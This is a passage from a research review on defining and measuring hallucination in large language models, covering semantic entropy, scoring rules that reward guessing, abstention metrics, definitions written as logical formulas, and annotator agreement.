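Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built a detector from agreement across samples. The difficulty is that a model can give the same answer in many different words. Their method therefore groups the sampled answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. If P(c | x) is the probability that the model's answer to question x has meaning c, then

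semantic entropy = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x),

where the sum runs over all the meanings. In the simplest version, P(c | x) is just the share of sampled answers in that group.

Suppose ten runs of the Alder Street question produce five answers that mean 2015, three that mean 2009 and two that mean 2018. The semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant 2015 and about 2.30 (ln 10) if they gave ten different years. If the chatbot expressed "2015" in ten different ways, entropy calculated over the wordings would also be about 2.30, which would greatly overstate the chatbot's uncertainty about the year.

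Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They measured how often a detector gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on internal states. The method can fail when it groups answers too finely. In one case, it separated answers that dated the launch of a television service to 1998 from answers that gave 1 October 1998, and so treated the model as uncertain.

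They aimed to detect only the hallucinations they called "confabulations", which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. They excluded systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained a misconception.

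This definition makes internal uncertainty part of the error, whereas other definitions of hallucination require confidence. Both kinds of definition could apply to a bluff, which is a confidently worded answer given despite the model's internal uncertainty.

### Errors made with high certainty

A detector based on uncertainty will miss errors that a model makes with high confidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in cases where the model can give the right answer.

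One study took questions that a model consistently answered correctly and put each in a slightly different setting. One prompt was written as if by a child asking for help with a school project. Another described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test, and included deliberate spelling mistakes and the advice that guessing is better than not answering. When the model then answered incorrectly, the study measured its certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy.

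An answer counted as certain if it scored above the threshold that best separated equal numbers of wrong and right answers. In the main tests, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above this threshold. With Mistral-7B and the child's prompt, for example, about 20% of the wrong answers had a first-token probability above 0.5.

A probability just over 0.5 is far from certainty, and any imperfect detector will misclassify some errors that fall near its threshold or beyond it. The results for Mistral's instruction-tuned version, which was further trained to follow requests, are more convincing because about 20% of its wrong answers had a probability of 0.9 or higher. Certainty in wrong answers was about the same for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model as for the 9-billion version, or slightly higher.

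These errors were also too consistent to be random noise. When Simhi and colleagues tested Llama on one set of trivia questions, 27% of the questions that produced a high-probability error under at least one of the two prompts did so under both, compared with less than 4% for randomly chosen errors.

The prompts were unusual and one encouraged guessing, so these percentages don't show how common such errors are in ordinary use. The study also left out questions on which a model is certain because it has learned something false. Semantic entropy would miss many of the resulting errors too, since a model that always gives the same wrong year has an entropy of 0.

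### Scores that reward guessing

In "Why Language Models Hallucinate", Kalai and colleagues explain why models might bluff even when their internal confidence is low. They trace this partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in that text, they expect a model at this stage to give wrong answers for at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but they argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining.

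Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and an abstention earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Even a birthday chosen at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but might still rate an abstention below an answer containing a hallucination.

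They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (their preprint misprints it as 2). A model that is 60% likely to be right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain. At 80%, it would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

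The effect on a whole test can be large. Suppose two models each know 60 of 100 answers and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstentions | Usual score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | −28 |

The usual score ranks the guesser higher, although it gives 32 false answers and the other model gives none.

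Kalai and colleagues also use abstention to argue that hallucination is avoidable. A program that answered from a calculator and a database, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate by their definition. Xu and colleagues' formula counts most abstentions as hallucinations, so the same program would hallucinate under it. The two papers disagree here only about what to call an abstention.

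The argument about incentives is convincing, but stating the scoring rule may not be enough to change what models do. The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tests four leading models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that all four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they scored worse than a model that always abstained.

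Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on an average of 20% of questions. When the prompt also told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

In another test, the prompt gave each model the probability that its answer was correct. The models' decisions about whether to answer still barely depended on the threshold. Moon got more control by applying the threshold outside the model, using P(True) scores adjusted to match the models' actual accuracy. This method answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 and 4% at 0.9. It did worse when Moon made the adjustment on one set of questions and applied it to another. These were small models answering short factual questions, so leading models may follow such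 rules better. Even so, a high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model is acting on its internal confidence.

Training can change how often a model abstains more directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" while training models on multiple-choice medical questions. At the highest reward, one model abstained on 41.0% of questions, and its wrong answers fell to 10.3%, from 32.5% at a lower reward. A smaller model learned to abstain on every question, which eliminated its correct answers as well as its wrong ones.

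### Abstention in hallucination rates

Recent benchmarks often give abstention its own category, but they differ in how it affects the hallucination rate. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions. *HalluLens* divides it by the number of questions the model answered. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), which tests memory in healthcare assistants, treats refusals as incorrect and reports the share of incorrect responses that are not refusals.

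Other benchmarks combine right and wrong answers in a single score. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) subtracts the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that answer from retrieved documents, deducts four points for each wrong answer. Under that rule, a system that is 70% likely to be right would score 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 on average by answering. Answering raises the average score only when the system is more than 80% likely to be right. Systems aren't told about the penalty, so the benchmark measures how they normally behave.

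Suppose a cautious model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 30, while a bold one gets 75 right and 25 wrong:

| Measure | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of all questions (*When Should LLMs Abstain?*) | 20% | 25% |
| Wrong answers out of questions attempted (*HalluLens*) | 28.6% | 25% |
| Wrong answers out of wrong answers and refusals (*MedMemoryBench*) | 40% | 100% |
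| Percentage correct minus percentage wrong (*AA-Omniscience*) | 30 | 50 |
| Average score with a penalty of 4 (*Why RAGs Hallucinate*) | −0.30 | −0.25 |

The cautious model has the lower hallucination rate by the first and third measures, and the bold model has the lower rate by the second. The bold model also does better on both combined scores, though with a penalty of 4, both models would have scored higher by declining every question. The *MedMemoryBench* measure is the hardest to interpret on its own, because a model that never refuses has a rate of 100% if it gets even one question wrong.

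*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows how a model's hallucination rate depends on how often it abstains. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B described people and things correctly equally often, in 38.80% of cases. But Llama's hallucination rate was 30.00% and Gemma's was 58.67%, because Llama abstained far more. Someone who reads only the hallucination rates might conclude that Llama knew more.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts any answer as a hallucination if the model should have abstained. In one test, the researchers gave models 100 questions without supporting text and treated abstention as the only correct response, so a true answer from memory would count as a hallucination. This definition makes sense for a system that must answer only from supplied documents, but it doesn't measure whether the model's statements are false.

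Evaluators must also decide what counts as an abstention. Helmholtz HZI's *Score Calculation* describes a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names. Moderate or extensive hallucinations ranged from 0% of responses for some leading models to about 65% for the weakest. Counting "limited" answers as partial hallucinations changed the range to about 0.5% to 92%. Moon used a language model to judge whether replies abstained, and compared its judgments with a rule that checked the first sentence for an abstention phrase. For one tested model, the two methods classified 20% and 1% of replies as abstentions, respectively.

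### The audit and survey by Kim and colleagues

Kim and colleagues argue that researchers should define hallucination as a confident wrong answer and count expressed uncertainty separately. They call a response confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, regardless of the model's internal confidence.

They audited 91 papers on text, published from 2021 to 2025 at five major conferences, with "hallucination" in the title:

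| How the paper defines hallucination | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A confident or plausible error | 32 | 35% |
| Any factual error | 36 | 40% |
| Output unfaithful to a source | 19 | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4 | 4% |

The 35% figure combines confidence with plausibility, which Kim and colleagues treat as the same thing, so the share that requires a confident tone could be lower. At least one entry is also doubtful. The audit lists *HalluLens* under "any factual error", although that paper criticizes other work for treating factual errors as hallucinations.

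Kim and colleagues also write that 77% of hallucination methods consider uncertainty estimation or use it as a stand-in for hallucination. But their table lists only 11 of the 91 papers (12%) as using it that way. Most of the 77% are papers that treat all errors alike, or that the audit had already set aside because they defined hallucination as unfaithfulness or self-contradiction.

The team then surveyed 24 researchers who had been first author on a hallucination paper. Of these, 23 agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work did so. They answered before seeing the team's proposal, so they were less likely to be agreeing just to be polite. But the sample is small, and "uncertainty" in the question covered both what models express and what researchers estimate. A respondent could want to distinguish hallucination from a detector's uncertainty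 score and still count a hedged falsehood as a hallucination.

When asked which distinctions mattered most, 19 of the 24 authors chose whether an error comes from a model lacking knowledge or misapplying knowledge it has. In the audit, 15% of papers had concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and most of those had not tested whether rephrasing the question would fix the error.

### Three labels for wrong answers

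To make that distinction, Kim and colleagues use their test of repeating a failed question in different versions. They give the question one of three labels:

- It is a semantic illusion if any version produces the correct answer.
- It is expressed uncertainty if no version produces the correct answer and at least one produces an expression of doubt.
- It is a confabulation if every version produces a wrong answer without any doubt.

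They count semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, and expressed uncertainty as something else.

This use of "confabulation" nearly reverses the one by Farquhar and colleagues, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. The model that sometimes gave the right target for sotorasib was confabulating in the 2024 sense, but its wrong answer is a semantic illusion in the 2026 sense because another run produced the right one. Other recent work, such as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, still uses the older meaning.

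Kim and colleagues applied the labels to factual questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They used two sets of instructions. One set asked only for an answer. The other added an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The shares of wrong answers changed as follows:

| Label | Answer-only instructions | With "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0.36 | 0.04 |
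| Semantic illusion | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.02 | 0.32 |

The instruction that permits abstaining is added to the test used for labelling, not to the original question. With it, the share of wrong answers that count as hallucinations falls from 0.98 to 0.68. This drop can occur without any change to the answers a user would have seen, so it doesn't show that permission to abstain eliminated most confabulations.

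The Alder Street question, with 2012 as the correct answer, shows how this happens:

| Reply to the original question | Replies to the other versions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 2015." | All give wrong years without doubt | Confabulation |
| "It opened in 2015." | None gives 2012, but one is "I don't know" | Expressed uncertainty |
| "Perhaps it opened in 2015." | One gives 2012 | Semantic illusion |
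| "I don't know." | One gives 2012 | Semantic illusion |

In the second row, the model gave the user a false answer without hedging, but this isn't labeled a hallucination because the model expressed doubt elsewhere. In the last row, the model declined to answer, but this is labeled a hallucination because the model answered correctly elsewhere. Both results contradict the definition of a hallucination as a confident wrong answer. Kim and colleagues warn that more paraphrases can turn confabulations into semantic illusions, but adding a single instruction caused a much larger change.

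The experiment does show that the models would express doubt, when invited to, about most questions they persistently got wrong. But this is hard to interpret as a sign of internal uncertainty, because one "I don't know" among many versions is enough for the label, and Moon found that an invitation to abstain can by itself greatly increase abstention.

The simplest fix would be to record separately whether the original reply expressed doubt and whether any other version produced the correct answer. An unhedged "2015" would then remain a confident error regardless of the model's other answers, and researchers could still find out whether rephrasing helps.

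### The tests of 14 methods

Kim and colleagues used their labels to evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the same two models. They gave the methods only the original questions.

The clearest result is that, with the answer-only labels, methods based on uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Only methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%. These results support trying a rephrased question before building a system to retrieve documents. Some of the gap between the two types of error is unsurprising, since a question that a model can sometimes answer is probably easier to correct than one it never answers.

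The detection results are less clear. Seven uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest average scores to questions labelled as expressed uncertainty (0.61, against 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions). When the labelling allowed "I don't know", they missed 50.4% of the remaining confabulations, though this miss rate varied widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points.

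Kim and colleagues conclude that these detectors mostly find expressed uncertainty, and they count a high score on such questions as a failure. But many of these questions received the label only because the model expressed doubt in reply to a different prompt. If its original reply was false and expressed no doubt, a detector that flagged it did what a user would want, and may have picked up internal uncertainty that the reply did not express.

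They also compared the signals that detectors use. Signals from the wording worked best for expressed uncertainty and worst for confabulations, while signals from internal states detected confabulations best. This is a reason to use signals other than wording when a model sounds sure, though the evidence comes from only a few methods and two fairly small models.

### Whether to require confidence

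The main argument for counting only confident errors as hallucinations is that readers have no reason to check a claim stated without hedging. That justifies reporting hedged and unhedged errors separately, but it doesn't show that hedged errors aren't hallucinations.

A definition of hallucination that requires internal confidence would probably exclude familiar examples such as DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays. The same sentence could also count as a hallucination from one model but not from another, depending on the probability each model assigns to it. Users can't see those probabilities, and different measures of internal confidence may disagree. A definition that requires internal uncertainty instead would exclude the high-confidence errors that Simhi and colleagues found.

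A definition that requires expressed confidence is easier to apply but also easier to exploit. A developer could train a chatbot to put "perhaps" before every claim, and its hallucination rate would fall even if it invented as many court cases as before. A lawyer would still waste time searching for them. Hedges are useful only if they distinguish doubtful claims from reliable ones, and a hallucination rate that excludes hedged errors doesn't measure whether they do.

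Liu and colleagues, whose definition has no confidence condition, treat hedging as part of the claim, so "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different statements. This avoids treating a cautious statement as a flat falsehood. An evaluator can test "X is 70% likely to be true", but their framework excludes vaguer statements such as "X is likely true". It therefore doesn't solve the problem of the chatbot that always says "perhaps", because an evaluator would have nothing definite to test.

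Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat confidence as a matter of degree in *Tone Matters*. They asked models about details missing from images, such as the number on an illegible access card. Human annotators decided whether each response was a hallucination, and a language model rated its severity from 1 to 5 according to how confident and specific the unsupported content was.

Hong and colleagues had annotators make a yes-or-no decision, accepting responses that expressed "appropriate uncertainty" and rejecting ones that fabricated specific details. If a model that cannot read the card replies "The number might be 4417", it expresses uncertainty and also fabricates a detail. A severity rating can mark this reply as a milder error than "The number is 4417" while still counting it as a fabrication.

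## How the attributes are combined into definitions

Most published definitions of hallucination combine attributes, so they can be written as formulas with "and", "or" and "not". For example, the reply "The number might be 4417" is a hallucination if a definition requires only an unsupported claim, but not if it also requires a confident tone. Adding an attribute with "and" can only narrow a definition, and adding one with "or" can only broaden it. Two definitions that mention the same attributes can therefore cover quite different outputs.

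### Published definitions as formulas

To show how much definitions of hallucination vary, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues quote three. Xiao and Wang (2021) define it as "false information not supported by the input", Zhang and others (2023) as "exceedingly confident, yet erroneous, assertions", and Ji and others (2023) as "plausible-sounding but unfaithful or nonsensical information".

More recent definitions use other attributes. *HuDEx* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to detect hallucinations and explain its verdicts. The paper's definition of hallucination includes content that the user did not request. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) has a grading rule for answers based on clinical text. *Do No Harm?* (2026), a study of medical chatbots on the web, includes incomplete and irrelevant answers in its definition.

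| Source | An output is a hallucination if it is... |
|---|---|
| Xiao and Wang | false and not supported by the input |
| Zhang and others | confident and wrong |
| Ji and others | plausible and (unfaithful or nonsensical) |
| Lee and colleagues | factually incorrect or not requested |
| *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* | not supported by the input or medically false |
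| *Do No Harm?* | fluent and (factually incorrect or incomplete or irrelevant) |
| Hosseini and colleagues | plausible as an idiom and not a real idiom |
| Kim and colleagues | incorrect and not hedged |

Researchers' labels don't always follow their definitions. Hosseini and colleagues count an invented idiom as hallucinated only if it sounds idiomatic, but their annotators also label word-for-word translations as hallucinated, even when they don't sound idiomatic. Lee and colleagues trained their detector on labels from three existing datasets that don't all use the same definition. In two of them, responses are checked against supplied background knowledge, while in the third they are checked against facts without any being supplied.

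Definitions that count content the user did not request as hallucination also cover errors that others exclude. Liu and colleagues describe an agent told to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent states that it is clicking "Submit", it has hallucinated a button. If it identifies the available buttons correctly but ignores its goal, they call the error a failure to follow instructions, not a hallucination.

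### The difference between "and" and "or"

Xiao and Wang's definition and the clinical grading rule use almost the same two attributes, but one joins them with "and" and the other with "or". Under the clinical rule, a response passes only if every relevant claim is both grounded in the input and medically sound.

The two rules differ most when the source is wrong. Suppose again that the Alder Street record gives the clinic's opening year as 2015, but the clinic opened in 2012. "It opened in 2015" is supported but false, and "It opened in 2012" is true but unsupported. Both sentences are hallucinations under the "or" rule, and neither is under the "and" rule. A system judged by the "or" rule could avoid a hallucination only by not stating the year. That strictness is reasonable in a hospital, where it is dangerous for a model to repeat an impossible dose from a patient's notes. But the resulting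 score doesn't show whether the error came from the model or the notes.

Valjakka and colleagues use a rule between these two for factual correctness. If R is the set of reference answers and C(y) is the set of claims in an output y, then

y is a hallucination exactly when, for at least one c in C(y), R ⊨ ¬c or (c is specific and c is false).

Under this rule, a false addition counts as a hallucination if it is specific, such as a name or a date, but a true addition does not. A claim that contradicts the reference counts as a hallucination even if the reference is wrong.

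Their tests of GPT-5.4 showed that an automatic judge's labels can change greatly depending on whether it applies this rule or strict faithfulness. With GPT-5-mini, changing the length and structure of the instructions but not the criterion made no detectable difference.

### A definition with numerical thresholds

Sahoo and colleagues turned "plausible but unfaithful" into a numerical rule for explanations of a model's reasoning. An explanation is hallucinated exactly when

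P ≥ 4 and F ≤ 2,

where P is its plausibility score and F its faithfulness score. Both scores start at 1 and gain a point for each feature that a program finds:

| Plausibility (P) | Faithfulness (F) |
|---|---|
| At least 10 tokens long | Repeats at least 30% of the question's keywords |
| At least 20 tokens long | Contains the model's answer |
| At least two markers such as "first" | Consecutive steps share enough words |
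| At least two keywords from the question | Contains a connective such as "because" |
| Neighbouring sentences share enough words | |

An explanation therefore has to show at least three of the five plausibility features and at most one of the four faithfulness features.

Sahoo and colleagues justify the thresholds in two ways. They report that P ≥ 4 picks out the most plausible quarter of 1,000 explanations and F ≤ 2 the least faithful quarter. They also report that these thresholds agreed best with human labels, with an F1 score of 0.84. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases that the rule finds, and 1 is perfect.)

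The claim about quarters doesn't fit the paper's main results, in which 999 explanations averaged 4.15 for plausibility and 4.32 for faithfulness. If only a quarter of the explanations had scored 4 or more for plausibility, the average could not exceed 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 6 = 3.75. The formula allows a score of 6, although the paper reports plausibility out of 5. If a quarter had scored 2 or less for faithfulness, that average could not exceed 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.25. The thresholds may have come from a different set of explanations.

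The rule labelled only 0.5% of the explanations (about five) as hallucinated. This is partly because both scores rise with repeated keywords and shared wording, so an explanation that scores high on one tends to score high on the other. The faithfulness features also don't show how the model reached its answer. The low rate is therefore poor evidence that the model rarely misrepresents its reasoning.

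### Eight outputs under five definitions

The clinic record can show how much the choice of formula matters. A system has to put this record into a sentence: "The Alder Street clinic opened in 2015 and has four doctors." Suppose this time that the record is correct, and that the clinic also has a pharmacy but no X-ray machine. The eight outputs are:

- Contradiction: "The clinic opened in 2012 and has four doctors."
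- True addition: "The clinic opened in 2015 and has four doctors and a pharmacy."
- False addition: "The clinic opened in 2015 and has four doctors and an X-ray machine."
- Hedged error: "The clinic has four doctors and perhaps opened in 2012."
- Garbled text: "Clinic of the four the opened."
- Absurd but grammatical text: "The clinic opened four doctors in the pharmacy of 2015."
- Omission: "The clinic has four doctors."
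- Abstention: "I don't know."

In the labels, "fluent" means grammatical, and "plausible" means believable to someone who doesn't know the clinic. A hedged claim is checked as if it had no hedge, unless the definition requires confidence. Nonsense makes no claim, so it is neither true nor false.

| Output | Unfaithful or nonsensical | Plausible and (unfaithful or nonsensical) | False and unsupported | Confident and wrong | Fluent and (incorrect, incomplete or irrelevant) |
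|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True addition | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| False addition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hedged error | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Garbled text | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Absurd text | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Omission | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Abstention | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hallucination rate | 75% | 50% | 37.5% | 25% | 75% |

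The hallucination rate ranges from 25% to 75% across the five definitions, although the outputs are the same. All five agree only on the contradiction and the false addition. Two definitions give a rate of 75% but disagree about half of the outputs, so equal rates don't mean that two evaluations found the same errors.

Some of these labels are open to dispute. An honest "I don't know" is fluent and incomplete, so it meets the definition in *Do No Harm?*, though that definition surely wasn't meant to cover it. The paper also lists "unverifiable content" as a type of error, which could include the pharmacy if the checker has only the record. The "confident and wrong" column follows Zhang and others' wording, which covers only assertions. Kim and colleagues classify every response as correct, openly uncertain or incorrect, so their scheme would presumably count both nonsensical outputs as hallucinations,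 raising the rate to 50%.

Other definitions give even more extreme results. Under the formal definition by Xu and colleagues, which *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* adopts, any departure from the single correct output is a hallucination, so the rate is 100%. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* counts a response as a hallucination only if the model answered when it should have abstained. The record contains everything the system needs, so the system never should have abstained, and the rate is 0%.

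The percentages only illustrate the range, because a real system wouldn't produce these eight outputs equally often. The choice of definition can also change which system looks better. Suppose two systems produce 100 outputs each. The first makes 12 true additions and 2 contradictions, the second makes 8 contradictions, and all their other outputs are faithful and complete. The second system looks better if we count all unfaithful outputs (8% against 14%), but the first looks better if we count only outputs that are both false and unsupported (2% against 8%).

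### Overlap, conflict and independence

Some attributes add nothing to a definition that already includes others. For example, adding "intrinsic or extrinsic" to "unfaithful" usually doesn't change which outputs the definition covers. A single claim can't be both intrinsic and extrinsic, because the source contradicts an intrinsic claim but neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic one. An output with two claims can contain one error of each type.

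How much unfaithfulness and factual error overlap depends on the source. If everything in the source is true, any claim that contradicts it is false. Kalai and colleagues use a similar relation in their theory, which assumes that the training data contain no errors. A false statement then can't be grounded in the data, so their lower limit on errors also applies to a definition based on grounding. But an ungrounded statement isn't always false, since a true statement may be missing from the data, just as the pharmacy is missing from the record.

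"Plausible" and "nonsensical" conflict. In the table, no output is both, so the definition "plausible and (unfaithful or nonsensical)" covers the same output as "plausible and unfaithful".

Nonsense can seem plausible to a reader who doesn't know the subject, particularly when it is written in technical language. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that advises a diabetic patient with a skin infection to apply insulin to the skin to treat both the infection and the blood sugar. They call this type of error "factually incoherent". A doctor would immediately see that the advice is nonsense, but a patient might follow it.

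How confident an error sounds is logically independent of whether it is intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic error, which contradicts the record, can be stated flatly ("It opened in 2012") or hedged ("Perhaps it opened in 2012"), and so can an extrinsic one ("It has a pharmacy" or "Perhaps it has a pharmacy"). In practice, models may hedge one type more than the other, but the definitions don't imply this, so it would have to be measured.

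A few attributes now do little to distinguish one output from another. Kim and colleagues argue this about fluency, and Kalai and colleagues leave nonsense out of their main analysis because leading models rarely produce it. Without the two nonsensical outputs, the first two columns of the table are identical, though an unbelievable error, such as a claim that the clinic has a ski slope, would still make them differ. The choice between the definitions in those columns therefore matters little for a model that writes sensible, believable prose. The choice between "unfaithful" and "false" still matters, because a fluent model can add true details as easily as false ones.

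### Attributes that describe the danger

Kim and colleagues arrange earlier definitions along two dimensions. The first is what makes the output incorrect, such as a conflict with the source or with the facts. The second is how plausible the output has to be, from merely fluent to unjustifiably certain. Plausibility affects whether a reader notices an error. How much harm an unnoticed error does depends on how someone uses the output.

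Including the second dimension makes a definition more useful for some purposes. Sahoo and colleagues require both high plausibility and low faithfulness because they want to find the explanations most likely to mislead people. A broader definition would count a garbled sentence and an invented drug equally, though only the invented drug is likely to deceive anyone. Excluding hedged errors likewise focuses an evaluation on errors that come without a warning.

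The drawback is that the hallucination rate can fall without any claim becoming more accurate, as with the chatbot that puts "perhaps" before every claim. Including harm creates a similar problem. Kim, Jeong and colleagues define medical hallucination by its effect on a reader, as any "misleading medical content". When physicians in their study annotated models' answers, however, they recorded the type of hallucination separately from its risk, which they rated from 0 (no risk) to 5 (catastrophic). A hallucination could therefore be rated harmless, which would be impossible if harm were part of the definition. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) considers importance in only one of its eight categories of medical hallucination, omissions, which count only if the missing information is clinically important and needed for a reliable assessment or recommendation. This avoids counting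 every short answer as a hallucination, but someone has to judge which omissions are critical.

Harm is also difficult to standardize. Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer might reflect the harm it would do, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. For example, an invented opening year for the clinic might do much more harm in a legal dispute than in a local history.

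A separate severity rating is useful because the most common errors may not be the most dangerous. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) classified 59 expert-confirmed hallucinations. Wrong numerical thresholds made up 42.4%, and changes to the strength or logic of a recommendation made up 23.7%. Fabricated attributions, the most clinically dangerous type according to the paper, were the rarest at 10.2%, so eliminating all of them would reduce the total by only about a tenth.

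Readers' responses also need to be measured separately. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* argues that research has become increasingly precise in defining hallucination and measuring how often it occurs, but has largely neglected how users perceive it. Including plausibility in the definition doesn't fill that gap unless someone asks readers what they believed.

It is better to define hallucination by the fault and record the other attributes separately. If annotators note whether each output is supported, true, hedged, coherent and complete, other researchers can calculate most of the rates in the table from the same data. They can't do this from a single yes-or-no label, because if hallucination is defined as "confident and wrong", for example, a "no" could mean a correct answer, a hedged error or an abstention. Separate labels take more work, and some, such as clinical risk, require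 an expert.

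## How reliably people and automatic measures apply the attributes

Separate labels for each attribute are only useful if different people choose the same labels for the same output. In recent benchmarks, people often agree on whether an output contains an unsupported claim, but they agree less on what kind of error it is, which words contain it and how serious it is.

### Agreement by chance

For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 17,790 responses that six language models wrote from supplied passages or records. Most of the annotators had degrees in English or communications, and two of them independently marked the hallucinated words in each response. They agreed on 91.8% of whole responses, but two people labelling at random would also agree fairly often.

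In the finished dataset, 43.1% of the responses contain a hallucination. If both annotators had said "hallucinated" at that rate but at random, they would both have said yes for 0.431² = 18.6% of responses and both no for 0.569² = 32.4%. They would therefore have agreed on 51.0% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the annotators used. With P_o for observed agreement and P_e for chance agreement,

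κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.918 − 0.510) / (1 − 0.510) ≈ 0.83.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.83 is high. The figure is an estimate, because Niu and colleagues published raw percentages and the two annotators may have used the label at different rates.

Correcting for chance matters more when errors are rare. GPT-4 hallucinated in about 5% of its answers to questions in this dataset. Two annotators labeling at random at that rate would agree on 90.5% of answers, so the same 91.8% raw agreement would give a kappa of only 0.14. Krippendorff's alpha, which many of these studies use, similarly compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it allows any number of annotators.

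Annotators can agree closely and still miss the same errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original RAGTruth labels with a refined set. The two differ in 1,546 cases, and in 676 of those the original annotators had marked nothing. In one of these, the source reported that 100 people were ill (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the response said "100 passengers and 5 crew".

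That is a plain mistake, but many of the 3,540 added spans are more debatable. The largest group (39%) are unsupported generalizations, and another 18% are inferences stated as fact. An annotator whose guidelines allow reasonable inferences might have been right to leave some of them unmarked.

### Votes on fluent overgeneration

SHROOM is a series of competitions in detecting hallucinations. Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024) describe the first one in *SemEval-2024 Task 6*. They defined the target as fluent overgeneration, meaning grammatical output with incorrect or unsupported content. They took 4,000 outputs from systems that translate, paraphrase or write dictionary definitions. They left out summarization because they thought they couldn't get reliable labels for it.

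The organizers picked fluent outputs themselves, using perplexity or their own judgment. Five paid annotators then answered one question about each output: "Does the following AI output only contain information supported by the Reference?" The labels therefore measure agreement about support but not about fluency.

The instructions were clear that omissions didn't count as hallucinations, but less clear about whether to judge statements against the supplied text or the facts. They described the goal as assessing "truthfulness" and hallucinations as "not supported by the facts", although the question concerned only the supplied text. An annotator who knew that a statement was true but unsupported by the text therefore had some reason to give either answer.

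The annotators split three to two on 29% to 32% of the outputs, depending on the part of the dataset. The label for one disputed item depended on whether a "cigarette" has to contain tobacco. Mickus and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a matter of degree and that speakers differ about what counts as hallucination.

The votes are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem. Five people tossing coins would split three to two 62.5% of the time, so the annotators did much better than chance. But even if every output had a clear answer and each annotator independently got it right 80% of the time, they would still split three to two on about 26% of outputs. Some of the splits must reflect carelessness or haste, and Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that a larger group of annotators might have produced clearer majorities.

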